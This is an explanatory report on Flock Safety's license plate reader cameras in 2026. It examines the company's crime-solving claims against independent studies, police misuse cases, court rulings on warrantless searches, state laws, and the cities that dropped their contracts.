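"Assisted" can also mean very little. A detective who routinely runs every suspect's plate has used Flock in all of those cases, whether or not the results mattered. Some apparent successes also don't lead to convictions. In Bow Mar, Colorado, an officer issued Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a package because a Flock camera had recorded her truck in town around that time. The department dropped the case after she spent two weeks assembling evidence of her innocence, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. In another well-known case, police used Flock to find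 a former officer accused of threatening a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival, but a grand jury declined to bring charges, Rankin and Lauer report.

Langley gave two sets of totals for July 2026. He wrote in his blog post that Flock "detected" over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars, and told The Verge that it "helped find" almost a thousand people and over 22,000 cars. The car figures are compatible, and the missing-person figures differ only slightly. The difference between "detected" and "helped find" matters more, because a camera can detect a stolen car that police never catch, or one whose hot-list entry is out of date.

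Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) puts reported vehicle thefts in 2025 at over 650,000, or about 54,000 a month. If July 2026 was similar, 22,000 cars would be roughly 40% of all cars stolen in the country that month. That share is more plausible if the figure counts stolen cars that passed a camera than if it counts cars that police recovered because of one.

Flock also publishes individual success stories in a searchable hub, which had more than 3,000 of them by November, as Roebuck (2026) reported in *From missing children to homicide suspects*. Flock meant the hub as a showcase, not a list of a million cases, but outsiders can at least look into the cases it contains.

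### The dispute over Flock's 2024 study

Flock had made a similar claim in February 2024, when its *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* put the number of crimes solved using its technology at 700,000 a year. According to Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway*, the company surveyed customers between April and June 2023 and compared their answers with FBI data, using a regression meant to separate the cameras' effect from differences between departments.

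One study found that an additional camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% increase in the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by making an arrest. For a department with 200 officers, that would mean adding 200 cameras. The result is only a correlation, and departments that can afford so many cameras may differ in other ways.

Two Flock employees wrote the study and consulted two academics, Johnny Nhan and Richard Helfers, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*. The next month Nhan said he "would have done things much differently." He had found police departments' records "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He also said that he and Helfers had joined late and that he had concerns about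 the framing, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls*.

Flock had presented the academics' involvement as a sign of its openness. Its press release, carried by SecurityInformed, quoted Nhan calling the company "fully transparent and accessible." His two statements don't necessarily conflict, since a company can share all its data with a researcher even if the data is poor. Flock now invites outside criticism of its survey and supplied installation records for a much better study in 2026.

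### What independent studies found

The strongest experiments are old and tested plate readers on patrol cars. *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2011) compared patrols in Mesa that used plate readers with patrols that checked plates by hand. Officers with readers checked eight to ten times as many plates and got nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles, but car theft did not fall. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Cynthia Lum and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial at 30 crime hot spots that found no detectable effect on theft either.

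Fixed cameras are closer to what Flock sells, but their effect is harder to isolate. Christopher Koper and Lum studied a large network in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2019. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. John Shjarback and James Sarkos found in *An evaluation of a major expansion* (2025) that shootings, car thefts and property crimes fell in Atlantic City, New Jersey, after the city put cameras at every entrance and exit. The city had started another anti-crime program in the same month, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

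The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a larger evaluation, which recruited 93 agencies in 27 states. It could have helped answer this question, but the institute lists it as completed in June 2024 with no publications.

The best evidence is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. Flock provided the installation dates but did not fund the work. They followed 216 agencies that installed their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 and compared them with agencies of similar size that had no Flock cameras or had not installed them yet. In the first year, car thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison group, and the share of thefts that led to an arrest rose about 16%. Recovered cars came back roughly six hours sooner, but police did not recover a larger share of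 stolen cars. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams suggest this is because owners find many stolen cars themselves and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

West, a researcher at the Institute for Justice, raises a serious objection in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026). Thefts were already falling in the four months before the cameras arrived, and arrests were already rising in the last three of those months. A police chief who buys cameras because car theft is bad may also assign more officers to it, and those officers could account for some of the improvement. Thefts are also likely to fall after an unusually bad year, even without cameras.

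The paper's second measure, the ratio of car theft to other property crime, largely avoids this problem because it had been following similar trends in agencies with and without cameras. The decline on that measure was 5.2%. A separate crackdown on car theft that started at the same time as the cameras could still explain some of the decline, but 5% is a more credible estimate than 11%.

The arrest figures also allow a rough test of Langley's statement to Fortune (2026) that Flock helps solve crimes "that would otherwise go unsolved." If Flock assists in a fifth of solved cases and police would have solved none of those without it, adopting the cameras should raise the number of solved cases by a quarter, for example from 80 to 100. Mourtgos and Adams found a 16% rise for car theft, where plate readers should help most, and part of that rise began before installation. The comparison is loose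 because the survey covers all crimes and includes departments with older, larger networks, but it suggests that police would have solved many of the "assisted" cases anyway.

The head of the Atlanta Police Foundation told council members in May 2026 that police solve nearly all major homicide cases through the camera network. But FBI data show that the city's homicide clearance rate fell from 53.4% in 2021 to 48% in 2025, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). The clearance rate for car theft barely changed, from 9.9% to 10.2%. The police chief gave a far higher homicide clearance rate for 2025, 77.55%, and the department did not explain the discrepancy to the outlet.

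Detectives can use cameras in most of the cases they solve and still not solve more cases, if the footage replaces other evidence they would have found. Atlanta's figures can't prove that this happened, because they don't show what the rates would have been without the cameras.

In August, Tech Policy Press's *Unless Flock is reined in, mass video surveillance will grow* argued that there is "simply no real evidence" that plate readers cause major drops in crime. That remains true of major drops, since the 2026 paper found a modest effect on one crime and did not examine violence.

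### Langley's trade-off argument

Langley said in April that occasional misuse was a trade-off he could make, and in October he still argued that the rewards outweigh the risks, according to Slashdot's *Flock CEO Defends Surveillance Tech Amid National Backlash* (2026). He gives several reasons besides the million crimes.

He says the certainty of being caught deters criminals. That may well be right, but capture is far from certain even with the cameras. Police cleared 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16% improvement would raise that to about 9.5%. He cites San Francisco, where crime fell 25% in 2025, as an example of a whole city made safer. Violent crime fell about 9% nationally that year, and he offered no comparison that would separate Flock's effect from other causes.

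Langley also argues that if the public trusts police with guns, it should trust them with cameras. But that trust usually comes with outside checks. Mourtgos and Adams point out that the FBI audits agencies that use its databases and can revoke their access, but that plate readers have no equivalent.

He told Duffy that a plate reader is "the dumbest way to do surveillance" because phones already record everyone's exact location. The comparison weakens his argument, since police generally need a warrant to get location records from a phone company.

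His better argument is that wealthy people can buy safety, while poorer neighborhoods suffer when a city gives up policing tools. The 2026 paper gives this some support, because car theft fell mainly in places where it had been worst.

Even if abuse is rare, the benefits justify some parts of the system more than others. The table shows what police needed in Langley's two main examples, the Brown case and an ordinary car theft.

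| Case | Age of the plate reads | Cameras used | Time to ask a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee abduction | Probably hours | Local | No |
| Colorado store robbery, with an arrest in 21 minutes | Live alert | Within a few miles | No |
| Brown University search | Days | More than 70 in the Providence network | Perhaps |
| Stolen car on a hot list | Live alert | Local, sometimes in other states | No |

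All four cases support having cameras, but none needed a month of data. Providence police looked back 30 days, but a week of records would have included the day of the shooting. Langley calls cases that need older records "exceptional," and he intends Evidence Mode to cover them.

Keeping camera data for a long time also exposes innocent travel. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to find a man with an outstanding warrant, which was a reasonable use. Reason Foundation reports that they then cited his repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, as grounds to search his car for drugs.

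Langley defends nationwide sharing by arguing that the United States has 18,000 police agencies, compared with 45 in the United Kingdom, and that criminals easily cross jurisdictions. This is a good reason to share alerts for stolen cars and abducted children across the country, but a much weaker one for letting an officer in one state look up any plate in another for any offense. Three-quarters of the agencies in Flock's survey said they helped neighboring departments at least monthly, which regional sharing alone would allow.

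A model bill from the Institute for Justice would require police to get a warrant only for location records more than 24 hours old, with exceptions for stolen vehicles and emergencies. It would have allowed the searches in Tennessee and Colorado without a warrant, and might also have allowed the Brown search as an emergency. The rule would mainly slow routine work on older crimes, and none of these studies estimates how many of those cases police would fail to solve as a result. It would have little effect on the reduction in car theft, the benefit with the best evidence, because police could still search for stolen cars without a warrant.

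## What does the law say about these searches?

Most states appear to have no law that specifically makes it a crime for an officer to look up his ex-wife on a plate reader, though prosecutors can often charge him with something else. Police rarely need a warrant to search the records. Almost every judge who has ruled on whether they need one has sided with the police, but a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled the other way on October 1, 2026. At least four federal appeals courts had plate-reader cases before them that autumn.

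### Is a personal search a crime?

The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that at least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime. Thirteen states require police departments to audit how officers use the readers, according to the Policing Project at New York University's law school. But the Institute for Justice, citing a news story, said in August 2026 that agencies across Virginia were not complying with the state's rules on plate readers.

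Georgia law makes it a crime to knowingly obtain plate-reader data for a purpose other than law enforcement, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the officer frightened anyone or profited from the search. The crime is a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature," which carries up to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine.

That maximum is light for someone who has followed a woman for a year. Georgia prosecutors often add other charges, such as stalking in the Bibb County cases. According to the Institute for Justice, three of the Savannah officers arrested in August each face two counts of misusing a plate reader and one of violating their oath of office. The oath charge is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

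Idaho has no offense like Georgia's. The state's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, has given two reasons for not charging George Oppedyk, the former Jerome County sheriff who looked up his wife's car. A February 2026 letter said his office couldn't prove a crime "beyond a reasonable doubt." Labrador later told The Post that he had no authority to prosecute because plate-reader misuse is not a "standalone crime" in Idaho.

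The two reasons are compatible if prosecutors could only have brought charges under more general laws, which would have required proof of something beyond the searches. Under a law like Georgia's, prosecutors would still have had to disprove Oppedyk's excuse that he was testing the system, but few juries would believe that a sheriff needed to test it hundreds of times with his wife's car. Labrador says he is working with legislators to close this gap in the law.

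Where no specific offense covers these searches, prosecutors have to rely on older laws, such as those against computer crime. Officers in Florida and Kansas have pleaded guilty or no contest to computer-crime charges. The federal computer-crime law is much less useful because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a woman's license plate in a police database. The court threw out his conviction because the law punishes people who get into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and he was entitled to use the database.

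An officer who searches Flock with his own log-in for a bad reason is in much the same position. The federal law might still cover an officer who secretly uses a colleague's account, or a former officer whose log-in still works. State computer laws have their own wording, and some cover officers whom the federal law doesn't.

Stalking laws can apply in the worst cases. They generally require a pattern of conduct that frightens or distresses the victim, or would frighten a reasonable person, so a single search isn't enough. A prosecutor can prove fear or distress fairly easily if the officer kept texting a woman about where she had been, but less easily if he tracked her without contacting her.

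Other prosecutors have relied on laws against official misconduct, as in the case of Cristian Morales in Wisconsin. In Texas, the indictment of Zachary Klein alleged that he had used official information for a nongovernmental purpose and with intent to gain a benefit or to harm or defraud someone. He received five years in prison, far more than Georgia allows for one count of plate-reader misuse. An officer can therefore face a harsher sentence under a general law than under a specific one. But a specific law also covers an officer who looks up a neighbor once out of curiosity.

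Even when a law fits, a prosecutor has to be willing to use it. Morales got six months in jail for seven searches, while the Wisconsin deputy accused of looking up a colleague 16 times in one day had not been charged by August.

### How the warrant argument works

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, which a judge issues if they show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. But these rules apply only to what courts consider a "search," and since the 1960s courts have mainly asked whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Most judges have held that looking up a plate number in Flock is not a search under the amendment.

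Their reasoning starts from the fact that anyone can see a license plate. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the driver's route.

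Critics of the cameras mostly accept that a glance at a plate is not a search, but they object to how many plate reads police can collect. One read shows that a car was on Main Street at noon, but several months of reads may show where its driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and whom she visits. Critics argue that people could reasonably expect no such record to exist, because police could follow one suspect for a while but could never follow every driver in town in case one later became a suspect.

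The Supreme Court has moved toward this argument in three decisions since *Knotts*.

| Case | What police used | Period covered | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | A radio beeper | One trip | No |
| *United States v. Jones* (2012) | A GPS tracker attached to a car | 28 days | Yes, because police put the device on the car |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | A phone company's records of which cell towers a phone had used | 127 days | Yes |
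| *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) | Google's record of phone locations | A few hours | Yes |

The *Jones* majority relied on the fact that police had physically attached a GPS tracker to the car, reasoning that would not help a driver photographed by a roadside camera. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions saying that long-term GPS tracking could invade privacy even if nobody touched the car. *Carpenter* made that idea law for phone location records. It also weakened a standard government argument that people give up their privacy in any information they hand to a company.

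*Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, went further. Police looking for a bank robber had used a "geofence" warrant, which makes a company hand over data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the court already treated days or months of phone records as protected, and the new issue was whether a few hours were too. Six justices held that they were. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

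If obtaining a few hours of phone location data can be a search, it is harder to argue that obtaining a month of plate reads can't be. But people carry phones into bedrooms and doctors' offices, and a phone reports its location whether or not a camera is nearby. A plate reader records a car only on the road, where somebody has installed a camera.

### Oklahoma and Alabama

Judge Sara Hill, of the federal district court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, was not persuaded by that difference. In *United States v. Kyle*, a drug case, she threw out evidence because a sheriff's deputy had searched Flock without a warrant. She wrote that phones also travel through public places in plain view (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

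In May 2026 the deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed the California plate on Melisa Kyle's car and looked it up on Flock, which returned a month of records with more than fifty sightings in several states. He then pulled her over, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. He had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the Flock search, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). Reason says Alaniz hadn't seen a violation when he entered those reasons, while Smalley says Alaniz had seen Kyle change lanes without signaling.

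Hill objected to police being able to "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period" and use the result for any purpose, but she did not hold that every plate-reader search needs a warrant. She described Flock searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice." In *Knotts*, the 1983 decision that is the main precedent for the police, the Supreme Court had said it would consider "dragnet-type" practices if they ever arose. Hill was, in effect, saying that they now have.

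Her ruling doesn't bind other judges. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. In late November, he refused to exclude Flock evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that the system records a car only when it passes a camera, and that the result is only a "snapshot" of the car at one moment. Hill had warned that the cameras could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that courts must judge the system as it is and "may not speculate" about what Flock will become.

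Lewis is right that courts should judge the present system, but "snapshot" is a much better description of one plate read than of fifty on a map. The stalking cases are also evidence of what the present system can reveal. The Post found only a few cameras on the routes that Marci Bakely drove in Jefferson, Georgia: one on the road to the supermarket, one facing a gas station, and two downtown. Michael Steffman nonetheless seemed to know where she had been. He also knew her habits, which would have helped him interpret what he saw, so a detective investigating a stranger would learn less from the same records.

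Observers disagree about which way the courts are leaning. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (November 10, 2026), Tokson argued that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason calls challenges to plate readers "almost uniformly unsuccessful" so far, and a Flock spokesman says *Kyle* contradicts "the overwhelming weight of authority." Reason and Flock describe the existing decisions more accurately, but most of those decisions came before *Chatrie*, so they are a poor guide to how appeals courts will rule.

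### The suits against Norfolk and San Jose

Kyle was a defendant trying to keep evidence out of her trial. In Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, people who have not been accused of anything are trying to stop the searches altogether.

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk with help from the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers also used the case to obtain the city's search logs. Norfolk's cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, or between three and four times a day, and Arrington's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026).

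On January 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city without a trial. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* explains that the judge applied the test from *Carpenter* and decided that the cameras don't capture the whole of a person's movements. He wrote that a precise answer to when such a system would go too far was "elusive," but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today." He left room for a different result if the network grows.

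The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, and their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer, filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) on April 13. Two precedents should help them. The first is the Fourth Circuit's 2021 ruling against Baltimore over planes that photographed the city for hours each day, even though the planes did not fly at night and people appeared in the images only as dots. The second is *Chatrie*, which the Norfolk judge couldn't have considered because the Supreme Court decided it five months later, as WV MetroNews points out in *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026). The appeal was still pending on October 7, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

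San Jose faces two suits over its network of roughly 500 cameras. In the first, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California represent two nonprofits, SIREN and CAIR California, and rely on the state constitution. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed that suit on October 2, the day after the Oklahoma ruling. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that he followed a California appeals court that had found no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (2026), the groups' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker, objected that El-Hajj had ignored the Supreme Court's concern about collecting someone's locations over time. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported on November 25 that the groups are appealing.

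Working with the Institute for Justice, three San Jose residents filed the second suit, a federal class action, in April 2026. It was still under way in October. The two cases could end differently because a state constitution can provide more protection than the federal one.

Other appeals courts may rule first. The Fifth Circuit heard arguments in a plate-reader case in early October. The Sixth Circuit is considering *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which police tracked a suspect without a warrant, and EFF and the ACLU have asked the court to require one (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). A challenge to the cameras in Illinois has reached the federal appeals court in Chicago (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). If these courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question.

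### Why judges struggle to find a middle position

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who specializes in the Fourth Amendment, expects judges to divide sharply. In a lecture reproduced in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argues that only two positions are coherent: querying plate-reader data is always a Fourth Amendment search, or it never is on public roads. He says most people would probably prefer something in between, but courts would find any such rule awkward to apply.

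One possible rule would depend on the number of cameras. The highest court in Massachusetts took roughly this approach in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), which involved four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. It held that using them was not a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be. Kerr objects that police would install just fewer cameras than the limit. National sharing is a further problem because a town with four cameras may be able to search data from 80,000 owned by others.

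A court could instead rule that police conduct a search when they combine records from different cameras. Kerr thinks this rule would be hard to apply too, because detectives have always connected scattered facts.

A time limit seems more workable. The Court used one in *Carpenter*, where it held that obtaining seven days of phone records was a search but did not decide whether the same was true of shorter periods. *Chatrie* has since made it harder to defend any particular number of days as a constitutional limit. Legislators, however, can choose 24 hours or seven days because it seems sensible, and change the limit later if it works badly.

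### Would warrants slow police down too much?

Police object mainly to the delay warrants would cause, as in Christian Quinn's warning about active threats. The Post reports that Flock's defenders and investors say warrants would make the system cumbersome. According to Smalley, some experts also say the technology would be much less valuable to officers if they needed warrants for long location histories.

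Supporters of warrants usually answer that police can already act without one in an emergency. That remains true after *Chatrie*, which still requires police to have either a valid warrant or a recognized exception (Glenn, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Geofence Warrants Are 'Searches' Under the Fourth Amendment*). In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court gave bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions as examples of emergencies. The detective looking for the kidnapped girl in Tennessee could therefore have searched at once. Stolen-car alerts would probably still be allowed without a warrant too, since they report a single new sighting of a listed plate, not a driver's history.

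The emergency exception addresses the objection about active threats, but police have a stronger objection, that a detective starting an investigation may not have the probable cause a warrant requires. In the Brown University case, police began with only a description of the car. Without an emergency, they would have had to ask a judge for the records of every car that fit the description, nearly all of them belonging to innocent people.

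A judge might not be able to approve a search by description. In August a federal judge in Mississippi, citing *Chatrie*, ruled that warrants for "tower dumps," which collect data on every phone that used a cell tower, are unconstitutional because they name no suspect. If courts treated searches by description the same way, police could lose one of Flock's most useful features in ordinary cases, even if they were willing to wait for a warrant. Searches for one known plate would be easier to defend, because the detective can tell the judge why she suspects that car.

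A warrant requirement would also give stalking victims only limited protection. Courts usually enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence, as Hill did for Kyle. An officer following his ex-wife isn't gathering evidence for a trial, so exclusion wouldn't deter him. She could try to sue him, but only after finding out about the searches. The requirement would protect her beforehand only if the software blocked searches without a warrant, or if officers feared the consequences of ignoring the rule.

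### What legislators have passed

State limits on how long police can keep plate reads vary widely. New Hampshire requires deletion within minutes, unless the plate matches one that police are looking for. Virginia allows 21 days and North Carolina 90. Georgia, which has one of the clearest criminal penalties for misuse, allows 30 months. New Jersey's attorney general has set a limit of three years. Flock's new seven-day default is shorter than all of these limits except New Hampshire's, but a department in Georgia or New Jersey can legally choose a much longer period.

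Some states also restrict what the data may be used for. According to EFF's list of state laws, Oklahoma has a program for catching uninsured drivers, and police may not use its data for anything else. Virginia limits who may search. Henrico County cut off its fire marshals' access to Flock in August 2026 after a review found that state law didn't permit it.

Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers in 2025, but only three states passed one, according to *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025). Virginia was one of the three. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted how police use the data.

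California has an older law, SB 34, that lets people sue over violations, but an appeals court has made it harder to use. In a case against Digital Recognition Network, a private company that collects plate reads, the court required the person suing to show "actual harm." King (2026) reports in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* that the ACLU's California affiliates and EFF asked the state's supreme court in September to review that decision. The groups argue that the mass collection of data on people's movements is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent. Under the appeals court's ruling, a woman whom an officer had stalked could probably show harm, but a driver who merely appeared in the database might not be able to.

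Some privacy laws could make abuse harder to discover. EFF has criticized several states for closing plate-reader records to the public, and opposed bills in Arizona and Connecticut that would do the same. States have a good reason to keep plate reads secret, since a stalker who isn't a police officer could otherwise request them. But a law that also closes the search logs would hide the records that led some victims and reporters to the officers responsible. A legislature could avoid this by closing the plate reads and releasing the logs with plate numbers blacked out, although people could then no longer search the logs for their own cars.

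Congress has done much less than the states, and no federal law governed police use of plate readers when The Post published its investigation in August 2026. By then, interest was growing on the right as well as the left. The Washington Examiner's *Flock off* described a run of mostly scathing coverage in July, including on Tucker Carlson's show, and Republicans introduced bills on plate readers the same month. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the cameras in late September, according to Kerr. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the bills by early December, so an officer's legal risk still depends mostly on the state where he works.

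## How have cities and residents responded?

Nearly 300 state and local governments dropped Flock between January and early December 2026, according to Klippenstein's *Deflocked* (2026). That is about 4% to 6% of the company's police customers, depending on which customer count is right. Residents drove many of these decisions by mapping cameras, requesting police records and speaking at council meetings. Some of these governments have stopped using plate readers altogether, and others have switched to a rival company.

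### How residents organized

Gioino writes that most people in the cities now fighting over Flock hadn't known its cameras were watching them, so opponents began by finding the cameras. DeFlock's volunteers identify plate readers and put them on a public map. In August they estimated that Flock had more than 100,000 cameras in use, while the company's figure was 120,000. DeFlock also tracks local decisions to drop the cameras.

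DeFlock The USA, a reader-funded site with a similar name, has its own map, a list of upcoming public meetings, a repository of documents, guides to taking action and a directory of local chapters. Its *Surveillance Daily* (2026) sums up each day's news for supporters.

Records requests have given residents some of their best evidence. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's Flock data, according to the Institute for Justice. The city shut down its cameras and covered them in August, without the resident having to show that any officer had stalked anyone.

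Opponents also organized a National Week of Action Against ALPRs from August 16 to 22. Shortly before it began, Security Management reported that thousands of people had pledged to take part in public meetings, town halls and other events. On their website, the organizers called blocking Flock "the first step in a larger journey" and addressed their demands to other surveillance companies as well.

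### Why the movement draws both left and right

People with very different politics have objected to Flock's database. In Albany, California, opponents worried especially about immigration enforcement, and the Texas abortion search alarmed supporters of abortion rights. Conservative critics focused more on government tracking. Charles (2026), in *This City Just Became the Largest to Nuke Flock Safety Cameras* on the conservative site Townhall, presented San Diego's decision to leave Flock as a halt to mass surveillance. Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, complained that Flock had sold cameras faster than local officials could ask questions.

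The movement's lawyers and politicians also come from across the political spectrum. The ACLU and the libertarian Institute for Justice have both gone to court over plate readers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, have introduced separate bills to restrict them.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Rankin and Lauer that the backlash against Flock in particular surprised him, since the technology isn't new and other companies sell it. He thinks the movement reflects a feeling that people may not want to be "surveilled all the time." He also called it the first sustained rejection of a police surveillance system in recent years, even as cities are still adopting drones and video analytics.

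### How many places have left?

The published counts cover different periods and kinds of decision. The largest detailed count is the *Flock Termination Tracker* from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. It records cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions that have terminated, suspended or declined to renew an agreement with Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the group's totals for late August. The San Francisco Standard made an earlier count, which Gioino cites.

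| Who counted | Period | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Standard | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82, of which 39 in 2026 | Terminated contracts |
| DeFlock | January to mid-August 2026 | More than 50 | Canceled, suspended or rejected contracts, and deactivated cameras |
| Andrew Ferguson | Up to mid-August 2026, with no starting date | More than 80 | Communities that "rejected or reneged on" contracts |
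| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214, of which 165 in 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |
| Klippenstein | January to early December 2026 | Nearly 300 | State and local governments that "dumped" Flock |

Ferguson's figure is close to the San Francisco Standard's, so he may have been using that number. DeFlock's count looks too low, because Secure Justice had logged about 75 decisions in 2026 by the end of July. Volunteers compile both trackers, and each probably misses some towns.

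Secure Justice logged 90 decisions in August, four times as many as in July. *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026) described a tenfold increase in the pace over a couple of months. That is about right if August is compared with the spring, when there were roughly eight terminations a month by the San Francisco Standard's count. The Post's investigation, Langley's apology and the week of action all came in August, so the monthly totals can't show which mattered most.

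Klippenstein links the December figure to an Engadget story on Flock's layoffs, Holt's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* (2026). If that figure is based on roughly the same definition as Secure Justice's, about 130 more governments left between the end of August and early December. That would be around 40 a month, well below August's pace but almost double July's.

Three hundred departures come to about 4% of Flock's police customers, based on the usual figure of 7,000. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026) cites a lower count that the Guardian gave in October, just over 4,800 agencies, which would raise the share to about 6%. Both percentages are rough, because some of the decisions are suspensions that a city could reverse and some of the governments may not run a police force. San Diego, with about 1.4 million people, also counts the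 same as a town of 5,000.

### Cities that left

San Diego's Flock cameras were already controversial in August, when a man dressed as Darth Vader came to a meeting to "praise" them. On October 13, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the contract, which gave opponents a majority on the council (McWhinney, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, 2026). Eight days later, the council's budget committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation (McWhinney, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*, 2026).

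On November 16 the full San Diego City Council voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members had switched sides around the time of the discovery that a San Diego officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. The timing suggests the allegation influenced them. Flock's new controls, announced three months earlier, evidently weren't enough to keep the council's support.

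Other cities have let their contracts run out. In Columbus, Ohio, Council President Shannon Hardin announced on December 2 that the city would not renew its contract, which expires on December 25. Hardin cited broken public trust and unresolved privacy concerns after a year of misuse allegations, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026). In September, Columbus had suspended an officer who allegedly ran hundreds of searches for a single plate.

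The city council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 on November 9 not to renew the city's contract with Flock, after dozens of residents urged it to leave the company, according to *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (Matos, 2026). Letting a contract expire is easier than breaking it, but the cameras keep recording in the meantime. Where contracts renew automatically, as Monroe's does in Washington State, officials also have to give notice to stop the renewal.

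Police departments have made some of these decisions themselves. Police in Lufkin, Texas, disabled all their Flock cameras after Zachary Klein's indictment. The Los Angeles Police Department said it planned to stop using Flock until it could resolve its concerns about data, privacy, security and sharing. It also drafted contract language that would bar a vendor from using city data to train or improve AI. Los Angeles was therefore objecting to Flock's terms, and might well use Flock again if the company accepted new ones.

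Some cities have left Flock for reasons other than police misuse. TechSpot reports that cities are also concerned about data sharing, the reach of the network and the price of the cameras.

### Places that kept the cameras

West Hollywood, California, renewed its contract without changes despite what Peter Jackson, a lawyer at the firm Greenberg Glusker, called "tremendous public rancor" at council meetings. The city has no police force of its own and relies on the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Jackson suggested to Gioino that council members may have hesitated to take away a tool the department had come to depend on. This is an outside lawyer's explanation, not the city's, but a council that contracts out its policing does have less control over how those police work.

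Atlanta's police also kept using Flock but tightened their internal oversight after their audit. In early December, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, added limits on surveillance technology in general, including plate readers. These limits would still apply if the county changed vendors, whereas canceling a contract affects only one company.

### Does leaving Flock end plate reading?

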